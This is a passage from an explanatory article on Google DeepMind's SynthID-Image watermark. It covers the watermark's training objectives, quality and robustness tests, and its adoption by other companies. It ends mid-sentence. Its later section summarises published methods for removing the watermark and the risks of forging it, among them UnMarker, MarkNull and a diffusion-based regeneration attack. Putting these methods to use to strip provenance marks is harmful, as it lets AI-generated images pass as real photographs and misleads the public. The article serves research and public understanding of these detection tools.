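# SynthID-Image: Google DeepMind's invisible watermark for AI-generated images

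## What is SynthID-Image, and how does it mark a picture?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, built SynthID-Image to hide a machine-readable signal in the pixels of AI-generated images. The signal is meant to be too faint for a person to see, but a matching program should still find it after someone has cropped, compressed or recoloured the picture. Google launched the system in August 2023 for a small group of cloud customers and later extended it to all of its image generators. OpenAI, Nvidia and Apple have since adopted it. Most of what is publicly known about how it works comes from a technical report by its developers, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues' *SynthID-Image* (2025).

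### Where an image came from, and how it looks

Provenance is information about where a piece of media came from and what has happened to it since. With an invisible watermark, the company running the generator puts a known signal into the image at the start, and anyone checking later only has to look for that signal. Estimating from an image's appearance whether a machine made it is a different task. Gowal and colleagues say tools that do this are generally less reliable, and they expect the task to get harder as generators improve. They add that even a perfect tool of this kind would tell a user only that some AI model made the picture, not which model or whose.

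The drawback is that Google's checking tool can't flag images from generators that don't add SynthID. ADM+S Centre's *Google's SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content*, an Australian explainer written when the tool had a waitlist, gave the example of ChatGPT, which did not add the mark. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID for images, so the example no longer applies to them. Google now prints "This is not a general AI detector" on the tool's front page, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*.

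Older ways of recording a picture's origin are easily lost. Cropping removes a logo in the corner, and taking a screenshot discards the metadata stored alongside the picture in its file. This includes metadata attached using C2PA, the industry standard for signed provenance metadata. SynthID's mark is part of the picture itself. According to Rijo, Google's FAQ describes the mark as embedded in the pixels of images and video, and mentions frequency components only for audio.

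SynthID-Image uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder adds the watermark to a finished image. The decoder scores an image for the watermark and reads its payload, the string of bits that the watermark carries. The decoder is "blind", meaning it receives only the image, not the unmarked original or the prompt. A detector is the tool or service, built on the decoder, that gives a user an answer.

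Testers judge such a system by its true positive rate, the share of watermarked images that the detector recognises, and its false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked images that it wrongly flags. Both depend on the threshold that the operator sets for the decoder's score. A lower threshold catches more watermarked images but also flags more unwatermarked ones, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Over a million ordinary photographs, a false positive rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.1% produces 1,000. Gowal and colleagues care only about false positive rates far below 1%, so they reject a popular summary score that averages performance over all thresholds, most of which nobody would deploy.

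Ordinary changes to an image, such as cropping, compression or a colour filter, are called transformations. Attacks are deliberate attempts to fool the detector, either by stopping it from finding a watermark that is there (a removal attack) or by making it find one in an image the system never marked (a forgery attack).

### From a cloud beta to other companies' images

Gowal and Kohli (2023) announced the beta version of SynthID on 29 August 2023 in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID*. Google released it to a limited number of customers using the text-to-image model Imagen on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for AI models. The basic design was already in place, with two deep-learning models trained together on a diverse set of images, one to mark images and the other to identify marked ones. Gowal and Kohli acknowledged that the tool "isn't foolproof against extreme image manipulations".

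Google then extended the watermark to its other generators and to AI edits of real photographs. From February 2025, Google Photos marked pictures that users had altered with its generative editing tool, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). Google warned that some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, could be too small to label. By October 2025, Gowal and colleagues wrote that the system was watermarking all of Google's AI-generated imagery. This may not include every image, since they also describe leaving certain difficult images, such as nearly uniform ones, unmarked as a sensible option.

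OpenAI adopted SynthID on 19 May 2026. Its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes using the watermark on images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API, through which other firms' software uses its models. OpenAI had attached C2PA metadata to its images since 2024 and wanted a signal that would remain if the metadata was lost. On the same day, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* named two more adopters, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the audio company ElevenLabs. It also mentioned an existing partnership with Nvidia, but that concerns video from Nvidia's Cosmos models and is little evidence that Nvidia uses SynthID on still images.

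In June 2026, Apple promised a hidden SynthID watermark on every picture from the new version of Image Playground, its image-generation app, according to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026). PetaPixel's *Apple's All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026) added that real photographs edited with Apple's AI features would carry the mark too. When Google opened its detector to the public in October, the tool did not yet support Apple's images. It covered services from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Romero (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models* that support for Apple would come "soon".

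Google has published several running totals, and the unit keeps changing:

- In May 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* gave over 10 billion "pieces of content", a unit that took in text and audio as well as pictures.
- In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues gave over ten billion images and video frames.
- In November 2025, Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* gave over 20 billion pieces of content.
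- In May 2026, Google gave over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio.
- In October 2026 the figure was over 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), a summary of a story in The Decoder. The headline has images and videos, while the text has pieces of content.

A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second counts as one video but 240 frames, so these numbers can't be compared to calculate a growth rate. None of them counts still images separately. But they are large enough that even a small error rate produces many errors.

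### Why the mark goes on after generation

A developer can add a watermark while the generator is making the image, which researchers call "ad-hoc" marking, or after the image is complete, which they call "post-hoc". Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. Some ad-hoc schemes hide a pattern in that starting noise. To check an image, the detector has to run the process backwards to estimate the noise, then look for the pattern. A post-hoc scheme takes a finished picture and produces a marked copy, so it needs no access to the generator.

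Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of ad-hoc marking have the advantage of being lossless, meaning the mark doesn't reduce image quality. They say they chose post-hoc marking anyway, largely because of the practicalities of deployment.

Google DeepMind's main reason for adding the watermark after an image is generated is consistency. Google has many image models and keeps replacing them. If a watermark depends on a model's architecture, it changes whenever the model does, and whoever checks an image must run a growing collection of detectors or train a "meta-detector" to cover them. A single post-hoc encoder can mark the output of every present and future model. Engineers can also debug, update or switch off the watermark without touching the generator, so teams inside the company depend less on each other. This separation presumably also made it much easier for OpenAI and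 Apple to adopt the watermark, since they could hardly have used one built into Google's own image models.

The other big consideration is how much compute detection needs. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to be routine, rather than something a curious user does occasionally, as research papers usually assume. Social networks, search engines and collectors of training data would run the decoder on most of what people share on the web, orders of magnitude more often than anyone runs the encoder. Reversing a diffusion process for each check would take a great deal of compute at that volume. A post-hoc decoder needs less, and an operator can reduce the load further by running a fast, less robust decoder first and a slower one after it.

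Post-hoc marking also has drawbacks. It always changes the picture slightly, so the developers must show that nobody can see the change. They argue that this is at least easy to study, since a marked image can be compared with its original, whereas an ad-hoc scheme may reduce the variety of images a generator produces, which is very hard to test for. The encoder also adds a delay, which Google aims to keep to a single-digit percentage of the generation time. With still images, the encoder cannot start until the generator has finished, while with audio and video much of the work can overlap. Finally, because an unmarked original exists, an attacker who obtains both versions can compare them.

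Once marked images are in circulation, every later decoder has to recognise them, so a flaw in the encoder lasts as long as those images do. The decoder is far easier to change, and DeepMind can update it continuously. Over the years, several versions of the watermark will accumulate, and checking for all of them takes more computing and makes it harder to decide what counts as a match.

### How the two networks learn

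Nobody designs the pattern by hand. The encoder and decoder learn it together, over a very large number of rounds. In the formulation that Gowal and colleagues give for the payload, a round goes like this:

1. The training program draws an image $x$ and a random payload $c$, a string of $C$ bits, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$.
2. The encoder $f$ takes both and produces the marked image $f(x,c)$.
3. The program picks a random transformation $\tau$, for instance a compression, a small rotation or a filter, and applies it. The result is $\tau(f(x,c))$.
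4. The decoder $g$ receives only this altered picture and produces one score for each bit. A positive score reads as $+1$ and a negative score as $-1$.
5. The program compares the decoder's output with the true payload and adjusts both networks to reduce the error.

Written as a single problem, the goal is

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,c,\,\tau}\big[\,\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x,c))),\,c\big)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(x,\,f(x,c)\big)\le\varepsilon .$$

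$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, payloads and transformations. Images are drawn from a chosen training distribution, transformations from a distribution of changes that preserve a picture's content, and payloads uniformly, so every string of $C$ bits is equally likely. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the decoder was. The perceptual distance $d$ measures how different two images look, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference the designers will accept. The goal is to find the encoder and decoder that make the fewest payload errors on average while keeping the mark within this limit.

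The developers name cross-entropy as a suitable loss, which is $\log(1+e^{-c_i z})$ for a score $z$ and a true bit $c_i$. If the decoder gives a bit a score of $+3$, the penalty is about 0.05 when the true bit is $+1$ and about 3.05 when it is $-1$. Because the error is measured after the transformation, the encoder gradually learns to put its signal into forms that survive the transformations.

No known formula for $d$ matches human eyesight well, so Gowal and colleagues rely on human viewers to decide what counts as invisible. The average over $\tau$ covers everyday changes to an image, but an attacker would pick the worst change available, and how to train against that remains largely unsolved.

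This procedure teaches the decoder to read a payload, but it does not teach it to tell whether there is one. Every image in the formula carries a mark. Given an unmarked holiday photograph, the payload reader would still put out $C$ scores, each with a sign, and so a string of bits that means nothing. Detection therefore gets an objective of its own:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tau}\big[\,\ell\big(g(\tau(f(x))),+1\big)+\ell\big(g(\tau(x)),-1\big)\,\big],$$

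under the same limit on visible change. Here $g$ gives a single score for the whole image. The term with $+1$ penalises the decoder for missing a marked picture, and the term with $-1$ penalises it for flagging an unmarked one. After training, the developers choose the threshold on this score to meet a target false positive rate.

Some competing systems have no separate detection step. They give every image the same payload and count how many bits match, which works only if the checker knows what payload to expect. Gowal and colleagues handle detection and payload reading separately and assume nothing about the payload's content, so a detector can tell whether an image is marked without reading the payload. In their detection formula, marked and unmarked images come from the same pool. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since in use the marked images are AI-generated and many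 of the others are photographs. They accept it so that the watermark will suit future generators, and correct for it when they set the detection threshold.

### Robustness, quality and payload size

Three quantities in the payload formula involve trade-offs. A large $\varepsilon$ lets the encoder change the image visibly, which makes the problem trivial because a barcode printed across a picture survives almost anything and holds plenty of data. A wide range of transformations requires a mark strong enough to survive the harshest of them. A large $C$ means more bits have to share the same small, invisible change. Unless training improves, a designer can improve robustness, quality or payload size only by giving up some of another.

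Larger payloads are also harder to recover in full. Developers often report bit accuracy, the share of individual bits that the decoder reads correctly. But identifying a source may require the entire string, and code accuracy measures how often the decoder gets all of it right. If bits fail independently and the decoder reads each one correctly 99% of the time, it recovers a full 32-bit payload about 72% of the time, but a full 136-bit payload only about 25% of the time. Raising bit accuracy to 99.9% lifts the 136-bit figure to about 87%. These figures are simplified, because accuracy can vary widely from one position in the string to another, as Gowal and colleagues note.

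The example uses 136 bits because SynthID-O, the version of SynthID-Image that DeepMind offers to outside partners, carries payloads of that length in images of 512 by 512 pixels, or one bit for roughly every 1,900 pixels. In principle, 136 bits could distinguish about $9\times10^{40}$ messages, but a sensible operator would use many of them for redundancy, so that the message remains readable when a few bits are wrong.

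How easily a watermark can be hidden also depends on the picture. A busy street scene has plenty of texture to hide a signal in, while a flat logo, a slow gradient or a sparse drawing has very little, and black-and-white pictures pose separate problems. Keeping the mark invisible in such images requires a weaker signal, which makes the whole system less robust, so leaving some of them unmarked can considerably improve the balance between invisibility and robustness. Higher resolution would also help, since it allows a fainter mark at the same robustness and payload size, but computing requirements limited the resolution.

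### What the payload is for

Detecting a watermark is enough to identify an image's source if only one company uses it on one model, but when several companies and models share it, a payload is needed to tell them apart. Gowal and colleagues see the payload as what makes a watermark a provenance tool. It lets one scheme serve different models and partners, where ad-hoc marking would need a separate watermark for each. When DeepMind provides watermarking as a service, payloads have to identify the customer. If a developer published an encoder for anyone to run, payloads derived from private keys would become more important, because the presence of a watermark alone would prove much less.

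SynthID watermarks are already used to attribute images to a company. OpenAI says its checking tool looks for a SynthID watermark "originating from OpenAI", so something in the mark must distinguish OpenAI's images from Google's. This is probably the payload, although OpenAI does not explain the mechanism.

Google also hasn't made public how it fills the payload on its own images. Gowal and colleagues explain the training objectives and the reasons for the design, but they withhold from their description of the method the architecture of the two networks and the settings Google uses in production, including the value of $\varepsilon$, the detection threshold and the layout of the payload. The 136-bit figure is for SynthID-O and may not apply to a picture from Gemini. An outside engineer could use the published description to build a similar watermark, but not to copy Google's.

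## How invisible is the watermark, and how well does it survive ordinary editing?

When Google launched SynthID in 2023, Gowal and Kohli wrote that the watermark didn't compromise image quality and remained detectable after filters, colour changes and JPEG compression. Two years later, Gowal and colleagues published detailed figures from tests comparing SynthID-O with seven watermarking models from other groups. People noticed fewer flaws in images marked by SynthID-O than in those marked by any rival, and its decoder failed to detect the watermark in far fewer edited photographs. However, SynthID-O is the version for outside partners, so these tests don't directly measure the watermark Google puts on Gemini images.

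### Why formulas miss visible flaws

Engineers usually judge invisibility with a formula. The most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, which compares the marked image $y$ with the original $x$ over all $D$ pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}\Big(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}(x_i-y_i)^2\Big).$$

PSNR is measured in decibels, and higher is better. Because the formula averages over the whole picture, a watermark that leaves a small but obvious blemish can still score well. Suppose one watermark shifts every pixel by 2 of the 255 brightness levels, which few people would notice. Its PSNR is about 42 decibels. Another shifts only a patch covering a thousandth of the picture, but by 20 levels. That patch might be plain to see against a clear sky, yet the PSNR is higher, at about 52 decibels.

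A watermark with a higher PSNR can still be more visible. *Pixel Seal* (Souček, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared nine methods on images that Meta's generator had made from DeepMind's prompts. Video Seal 0.0, an earlier Meta watermark, had the highest PSNR, at 53.7 decibels, but it left small, very visible artifacts. A model trained on user studies gave it a visibility score of 1.07, where 1 means that 75% of observers would notice the difference. Adobe's TrustMark-P had a lower PSNR, at 49.0 decibels, but a visibility score of only 0.19.

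PSNR also gives a change in blue sky the same weight as one in dense foliage, although people see the first far more easily. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) points out that watermarks often form regular patterns, which viewers notice in flat regions. A nearly uniform image consists almost entirely of such regions.

Black-and-white pictures are also hard to watermark invisibly, presumably because a faint tint stands out when nothing else in the picture has any colour. Gowal and colleagues found that the choice of colour space, the way an image's colours are represented as numbers, matters most for images with few colours or low contrast. Automatic measures are little help here either. According to *MT-Mark* (2025), PSNR and two popular alternatives don't fully capture subtle colour shifts. Some newer measures are neural networks trained on ordinary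 photographs, and rarely on logos, pixel art or sparse drawings.

### What human raters saw

DeepMind relies on people to decide whether a mark is invisible. During development, team members looked at an original and its marked copy side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The target was a success rate between 40% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test was demanding because the team could zoom in, used images they knew to be difficult, and had learned what each version's mark tended to look like.

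Outside raters had a more realistic task, which was to look for artifacts in one image at a time, marked or unmarked. The published study used 1,000 images generated by Google's Imagen 2 from 250 prompts in 25 categories, including logos, line drawings, pixel art and abstract art in greyscale. Each method received 10,000 ratings, half on marked images and half on unmarked ones, or five for each version of each image. The researchers mixed in ten dummy images with obvious flaws and threw out the ratings of anyone who recognised fewer than 70% of them.

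Image generators produce flaws of their own, so the relevant result is the difference between the artifact rates of marked and unmarked images. A difference of five percentage points means the watermark created new visible flaws in at least 5% of the images. SynthID-O had the smallest difference, followed by VideoSeal-1.0, Microsoft's InvisMark and WAM, another Meta method. StegaStamp, a 2019 watermark, had the largest. *WARP* (2026), an independent benchmark, also ranked StegaStamp last for quality, using automatic measures. VideoSeal-0.0 and TrustMark-Q did well on DeepMind's automatic measures but badly with the raters.

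DeepMind counts a mark as invisible if the rates at which raters find artifacts in marked and unmarked images show no statistically significant difference. Gowal and colleagues rank the methods in their discussion of the results, but don't state there whether SynthID-O met this standard. Even if it did, some marks could still be visible. If raters found artifacts in 20% of unmarked images, for example, then with 5,000 ratings of each kind a difference smaller than about 1.6 percentage points would usually not count as significant, though even one point would amount to ten million images in every billion.

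Part of SynthID-O's lead may also come from resolution. The study used images 1,536 pixels on each side. SynthID-O works at 512 pixels and most of its rivals at 256, so those rivals' marks had to be enlarged twice as much. Souček and colleagues found that enlarging a mark can spread it into flat areas and make it easier to see. I wouldn't quite call the comparison unfair, since creators do want large images.

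### Thirty everyday edits

To test robustness, Gowal and colleagues switched to 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, because they consider photo-realistic pictures the most likely source of misinformation. They resized the photographs to 512 by 512 pixels and applied 30 transformations, one of which leaves the image unchanged. The others include crops, rotations, flips, brightness changes, Instagram-style filters, blur, several kinds of noise, changes of file format, emoji and text laid over the picture, and combinations of edits. All are easy to make on a phone or in a social media app. The researchers limited the strength of the edits by having people judge whether the edited picture still looked reasonable and showed the same thing.

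The SynthID-Image paper reports results for each edit at a random strength and at its most severe setting. Each method used a single threshold for all edits, set so that it wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images on average across the harshest edits. Some earlier papers chose a new threshold for each group of edits, which makes a method look better than it would in use, where the operator has to pick one. Because the 0.1% is an average, the false positive rate for a particular edit could be higher.

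At random strengths, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked images and WAM, the next best, 90.62%. That is 2 misses in 10,000 against 938. The gap widened at the harshest settings:

| Type of edit, harshest setting | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 99.72% | 83.37% | 66.5–66.8% |
| Colour | 100.00% | 84.00% | 99.8% |
| Noise | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Overlay | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
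| Image quality | 99.99% | 99.38% | 100.00% |
| Spatial, such as rotation | 99.97% | 76.04% | 15.3–15.9% |
| Combinations | 98.06% | 55.96% | 27.1–27.8% |

StegaStamp survived noise slightly better than SynthID-O, but its mark is the easiest to see. SynthID-O did worst on combined edits, where it missed about one marked image in 50.

These results depend on image size. When the researchers repeated the test at the photographs' original sizes, which average only 469 by 387 pixels, SynthID-O's detection rate fell to 98.72% at random strengths (128 misses in 10,000 images, up from 2) and 97.22% at the harshest. It still did much better than the other methods. Gowal and colleagues point out that small photographs put methods with a higher working resolution at a slight disadvantage, because the marked image has to be shrunk afterwards. New AI images are usually much larger, though people often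 share small copies.

The figures also apply only to photographs. Logos, gradients and drawings were in the quality study but not in this one, and Gowal and colleagues warn that a watermark may be fragile in such images. Detection rates for the 25 categories that the raters looked at would have been useful.

### How much the choice of edits and rivals matters

DeepMind's researchers ran the tests themselves and chose the edits, and different edits can change the ranking a great deal. When Souček and colleagues at Meta combined a brightness change, a crop to half the area and JPEG compression, InvisMark still read 94% of its payload bits correctly, the best result of the nine methods. On DeepMind's combined edits, it read 56.57% correctly, the worst result of the eight methods and barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Part of the difference is probably because two of DeepMind's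 four combinations include rotation, while Meta's doesn't.

DeepMind had probably trained SynthID-O on many of the edits in the test, since compiling an exhaustive list of possible edits was a central part of its method. The developers of rival watermarks had other priorities. StegaStamp's developers, for example, wanted a mark that a camera could read from a physical photograph, but none of the 30 edits involves photographing a print or a screen.

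Gowal and colleagues also ran every rival at its default settings, so each had its own balance between invisibility and robustness. That balance can vary widely within one method. Souček and colleagues raised their watermark's bit accuracy on the combined edit from 86% to 96% by adjusting a single training parameter, but its visibility score rose from 0.30 to 0.56. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) instead scales every watermark to the same PSNR, 42 decibels, before comparing robustness. This is fairer in one respect, but two watermarks with equal PSNR can differ greatly in visibility.

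However, default settings can't easily explain SynthID-O's lead, because it came first on both image quality and overall robustness. The rivals' marks were already more visible than SynthID-O's, and strengthening them would make them even more visible. Retraining the rivals on DeepMind's list of edits might narrow the gap, but nobody has published that comparison.

Another possible explanation is the difference in scoring. SynthID-O and WAM have a separate detection score, whereas the researchers scored the other methods by how many bits matched a known payload. When they scored SynthID-O by its payload too, it still detected about 98.9% of marked images at the harshest settings. The rate for harsh combined edits dropped from 98.06% to about 92%, so the separate training objective for detection seems to help most when an image has had several edits.

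The comparison is also more than a year old. Meta's Pixel Seal, which carries 256 bits, came out two months after DeepMind's report, but Souček and colleagues compared it only with publicly available methods, which don't include SynthID-O. People make all these edits for ordinary reasons, so a high score is weak evidence that the watermark would resist an attack.

### Reading the whole payload

Finding the watermark is easier than reading everything in it. Averaged over the edits at random strengths, SynthID-O's decoder read 99.59% of payload bits correctly. If errors were independent, the chance of reading all 136 bits correctly would be

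$$0.9959^{136}\approx 0.57,$$

or 57%. At the harshest settings, bit accuracy was 98.07%, which gives about 7%. For harsh combined edits it was 89.46%, and the chance of a perfect reading would be less than one in a million.

Gowal and colleagues report only bit accuracy for SynthID-O, not how often the decoder read the whole payload correctly. The true figure could be quite different from 57%, because errors are unlikely to be independent. An average bit accuracy of 99.59% means about 0.56 wrong bits per image. If all the errors came from a few badly damaged images in which the decoder was guessing and got half the bits wrong, those images would make up about 0.8% of the total, and the decoder would recover the full payload from the other 99.2%. At the opposite extreme, if no image had more than one wrong bit, the decoder would read about 44% of images perfectly.

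Some evidence suggests that bit errors cluster by type of edit. Bit accuracy was 99.97% after colour changes but 98.57% after noise. If errors were independent within each group, about 96% of recoloured images would be read perfectly, compared with only 14% of noisy ones. Errors may also cluster within each group, if noise damages some images more than others.

DeepMind's tests did not use redundancy for any method. The simplest way to add it is to repeat each bit and take a majority vote. Three copies would leave room for a 45-bit message, still enough for about 35 trillion values. If errors were independent, the decoder would recover the whole message about 99.8% of the time at random strengths and about 95% of the time at the harshest settings, compared with 7% at those settings without redundancy.

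More efficient codes exist, and information theory sets a limit on what they can achieve. *StegaStamp* (2019) used this limit to compare watermarks with different payload sizes, treating each one as a noisy channel. If a bit is wrong with probability $p$, it can carry at most

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of reliable information. For SynthID-O this comes to about 131 usable bits out of 136 at random strengths, and about 70 after harsh combined edits. A code as short as 136 bits would fall somewhat below the limit, but 70 bits is still far more than an operator needs to name a company and a model.

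Redundancy works less well when errors cluster. If an edit wipes out the signal across a whole picture, all three copies of a bit are unreliable, so a majority vote can't reliably recover it.

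## Can the watermark be removed or forged?

Outside researchers without inside access have altered small samples of Google's images so that Google's tool no longer detected the watermark. It is much less clear whether anyone can forge the watermark. Gowal and colleagues discuss both kinds of attack at length, but their published results cover only ordinary edits, so the evidence on attacks comes from others.

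An attacker might remove a watermark to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph, or to claim it as their own work. They might forge one to discredit a real photograph, or to blame a company for an incriminating picture that its generator never made. They might also alter the payload, so that a real watermark points to the wrong source. Forgery is arguably more damaging than removal, because a successful forgery would make people doubt the watermarks that the detector does find. A missing watermark already doesn't prove that an image is real, since many generators don't add one.

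### How much the attacker can see

An attacker who has only marked images can alter them in ways that should damage a hidden signal, or practise on a substitute detector of their own, but can't tell whether the attack worked on the real detector.

Access to the detector removes that uncertainty. If an attack works one time in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who can check each result and try again has about a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 attempts. A yes-or-no answer still reveals less than the decoder's score would, because the score shows whether each change is helping. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, assumed that providers would let only trusted organisations query their detectors, partly because they considered watermarks vulnerable once the public could query them. Google opened its detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Romero reported.

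Before-and-after pairs are a bigger risk for a post-hoc watermark, because the difference between the two versions is the watermark. Google can keep the unmarked versions of its own images private, but a company that buys watermarking as a service sees both versions of every image it sends, so each new partner is another place where pairs could leak.

Attackers pose the greatest threat when they have the networks themselves. Gowal and colleagues consider the watermark so easy to remove when the model is public that they expect forgery to become the main concern. They also warn that releasing one model could endanger private ones from the same family, since attacks developed on one network often work on a similar one.

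### DeepMind's defences

The developers accept that "perfect security is impossible". They aim to make attacks by people without inside access too expensive to carry out at scale, and they prepared for stronger attackers than they expect.

Most of the protection comes from training. Developers can train the decoder on both ordinary edits and changes designed to mislead it, so that it learns to resist them. DeepMind also made sure that the watermark survives weak "regeneration" attacks, in which another AI model rebuilds the picture, possibly without the watermark. But protecting against more kinds of attack either reduces performance elsewhere or requires a more visible watermark.

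If every image carried the same pattern, an attacker could copy it from one image to another. DeepMind therefore trains the encoder to make each watermark depend on its image, so a copied watermark is less likely to work.

If the same prompt and starting noise gave a differently marked picture each time, an attacker could collect several copies and compare them. Gowal and colleagues therefore want identical requests to produce identical results. But a predictable mark is easier to remove or forge when the picture is simple enough for an attacker to guess what the unmarked version looks like, so they also want marks to vary between images that are similar but not identical. Nearly uniform images are the extreme case. Leaving them unmarked helps both security and image quality, but means SynthID can't detect them.

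Limits on detector queries slow down anyone who wants to test many attempts at removing or forging the watermark, or to collect enough results to train an imitation of the decoder. The limits presumably work less well against someone with many accounts.

Google can retrain the decoder or tighten the query limits at any time, but the encoder determines how much the marks vary and how closely each is tied to its picture, and any flaws in it remain in the images it has already marked. If somebody learned to copy those marks onto other pictures, Google could correct the encoder for future images, but the decoder would still have to accept the old marks or stop recognising billions of genuinely marked images. A new encoder might also have the same flaw.

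Whether a removal attack keeps working depends largely on whether it erased the signal or only disguised it. A better decoder could find a disguised signal, even in images attacked years earlier, but no update can recover an erased one.

### Removal tests by outsiders

The best-known removal attack is UnMarker, which Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. It disrupts the rates at which pixel values vary across an image, because they argue that any robust watermark must store its signal there. The attacker doesn't need to query the detector or have pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked images. They tested UnMarker on seven watermarks, using 100 images for each. Detection fell to 43% for StegaStamp, the most resistant, and lower for the other six.

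SynthID isn't among the seven, though the paper's introduction mentions it as an example of a watermark already in use. The widely repeated claim that UnMarker cut SynthID's detection rate from 100% to about 21% appears to come from Kassis's interview with the technology site The Register, quoted in United Nations University's *UnMarker the AI tool that exposes the fatal flaw in deepfake defense*. That account omits the number of images and how the researchers checked them, so the 21% can't be given a margin of error. The University of Waterloo's press release, *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, gives a vaguer success rate of "more than 50 per cent" across several systems, including SynthID.

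The 50% mark matters because Kassis and Hengartner count a watermark as defeated once its detector misses more than half of the attacked images. They reason that a coin toss would catch half of them. That standard seems too harsh, because a coin toss would also flag half of all real photographs. Suppose a detector checks equal numbers of attacked AI images and real photographs, and flags 21% of the AI images and 0.1% of the photographs. More than 99% of the flagged images would be AI-generated, so a flag would still be strong evidence that an image came from AI. The absence of a flag would be only weak evidence that an image is real, since about 44% of the unflagged images would be AI-generated.

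They also tried to undo their attack on the two most robust watermarks by cleaning the attacked images before running the detector. Detection fell further, from 43% to 15% for StegaStamp and from 40% to 16% for Tree-Ring. This suggests that UnMarker erases those signals. Nobody has published the same check for SynthID.

In *MARKNULL*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried nine removal attacks, two of them their own, on 20 pictures from Google's Imagen 3 generator. They built the attacks with only a publicly available image model, using no detector queries or pairs, then asked Google's Gemini app whether each picture carried the watermark. Gemini found the watermark in none of the 20 pictures after eight of the attacks, including UnMarker and both of their own, but the ninth and simplest attack failed on all 20.

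Twenty images are enough to show that the attacks usually work, but not that they always do. If the true detection rate after an attack is $p$, the chance of finding no watermark in 20 independent images is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14.$$

At the usual 95% confidence level, the detector might still flag up to about 14% of attacked images. Likewise, the failed attack might succeed up to about 14% of the time.

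Cao and colleagues don't report how Gemini did on the same pictures before any attack, as a control. The failed attack partly makes up for this, because Gemini still found the watermark in all 20 pictures afterward, which shows that they carried it and that the app could detect it. That attack is also a weak form of regeneration, the kind that DeepMind had prepared for. A stronger form, using a diffusion model, succeeded on every image. SynthID seems to resist roughly the attacks that DeepMind said it would, but not stronger ones.

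A chatbot's answer is a crude measurement, though, because it is the same whether a picture scores just below the detection threshold or has no trace of the watermark. The test therefore can't show whether the attacks erased the signal or disguised it.

The attacks also changed the pictures more than the word "imperceptible" might suggest. A gentler version of MarkNull also succeeded on every image, and its outputs had a PSNR of about 25 decibels against the marked originals. That is a typical change of about 14 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, compared with 2 levels in the 42-decibel example earlier. Cao and colleagues relied on automatic measures of quality, so it isn't clear how noticeable the changes would be. But people who see the picture online won't have the original to compare it with, and an attacker may not mind a slightly soft image.

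The two studies disagree about how well UnMarker works. If SynthID's detection rate after that attack were 21%, the chance of finding no watermark in 20 images would be less than 1%. But against Stable Signature, Meta's watermark, UnMarker did far worse in the second study than in the first. Kassis and Hengartner used it to cut the watermark's detection rate to 4%, while Cao and colleagues found that the decoder still read 93% of the watermark's bits correctly. Differences in image size, software version or how each team ran the attack could explain this, but whatever the cause, one laboratory's success rate is a poor guide to what another would find.

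In April 2026, a developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID without access to Google's systems. techyes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*, a repost of a Verge story, describes pictures in which the developer had weakened the watermark enough to fool detectors. Google denied the claim. The developer admitted that the watermark was still there, and the reporter had not tried the tool. If the signal remains, a decoder update might defeat this kind of attack. The developer also said that the watermark showed up in very plain images, which is consistent with DeepMind's worry about marking them.

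Three months later, Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) gave a more favourable verdict in its headline but added that the watermark "doesn't solve AI misinformation". The headline needn't contradict the academic results, since specialists with a powerful graphics processor may still be able to remove a watermark that most people would find hard to remove.

### Very little evidence on forgery

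Neither of the two academic studies included a forgery attempt, and Gowal and colleagues report no measurements of how well tying the mark to the picture prevents forgery. This lack of evidence doesn't show that forgery is difficult. Forgery is probably harder than removal for an attacker who has only images, because they must produce a signal that the decoder accepts rather than just damage one. The difference shrinks when the attacker has pairs or can query the detector.

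A false alarm can do much of the same harm as a forged watermark. In October 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted them denied this, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. There is no indication that anyone had forged a watermark, but the politicians still had to defend their pictures, as they would have after a forgery.

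Operators can make deliberate forgery harder by checking an image for the watermark and also comparing it with stored fingerprints of the images they generated.

### Why removal is always possible in principle

The requirements for a post-hoc watermark guarantee that a way to remove it exists. For an original image $x$ and its marked copy $f(x)$, a good system needs

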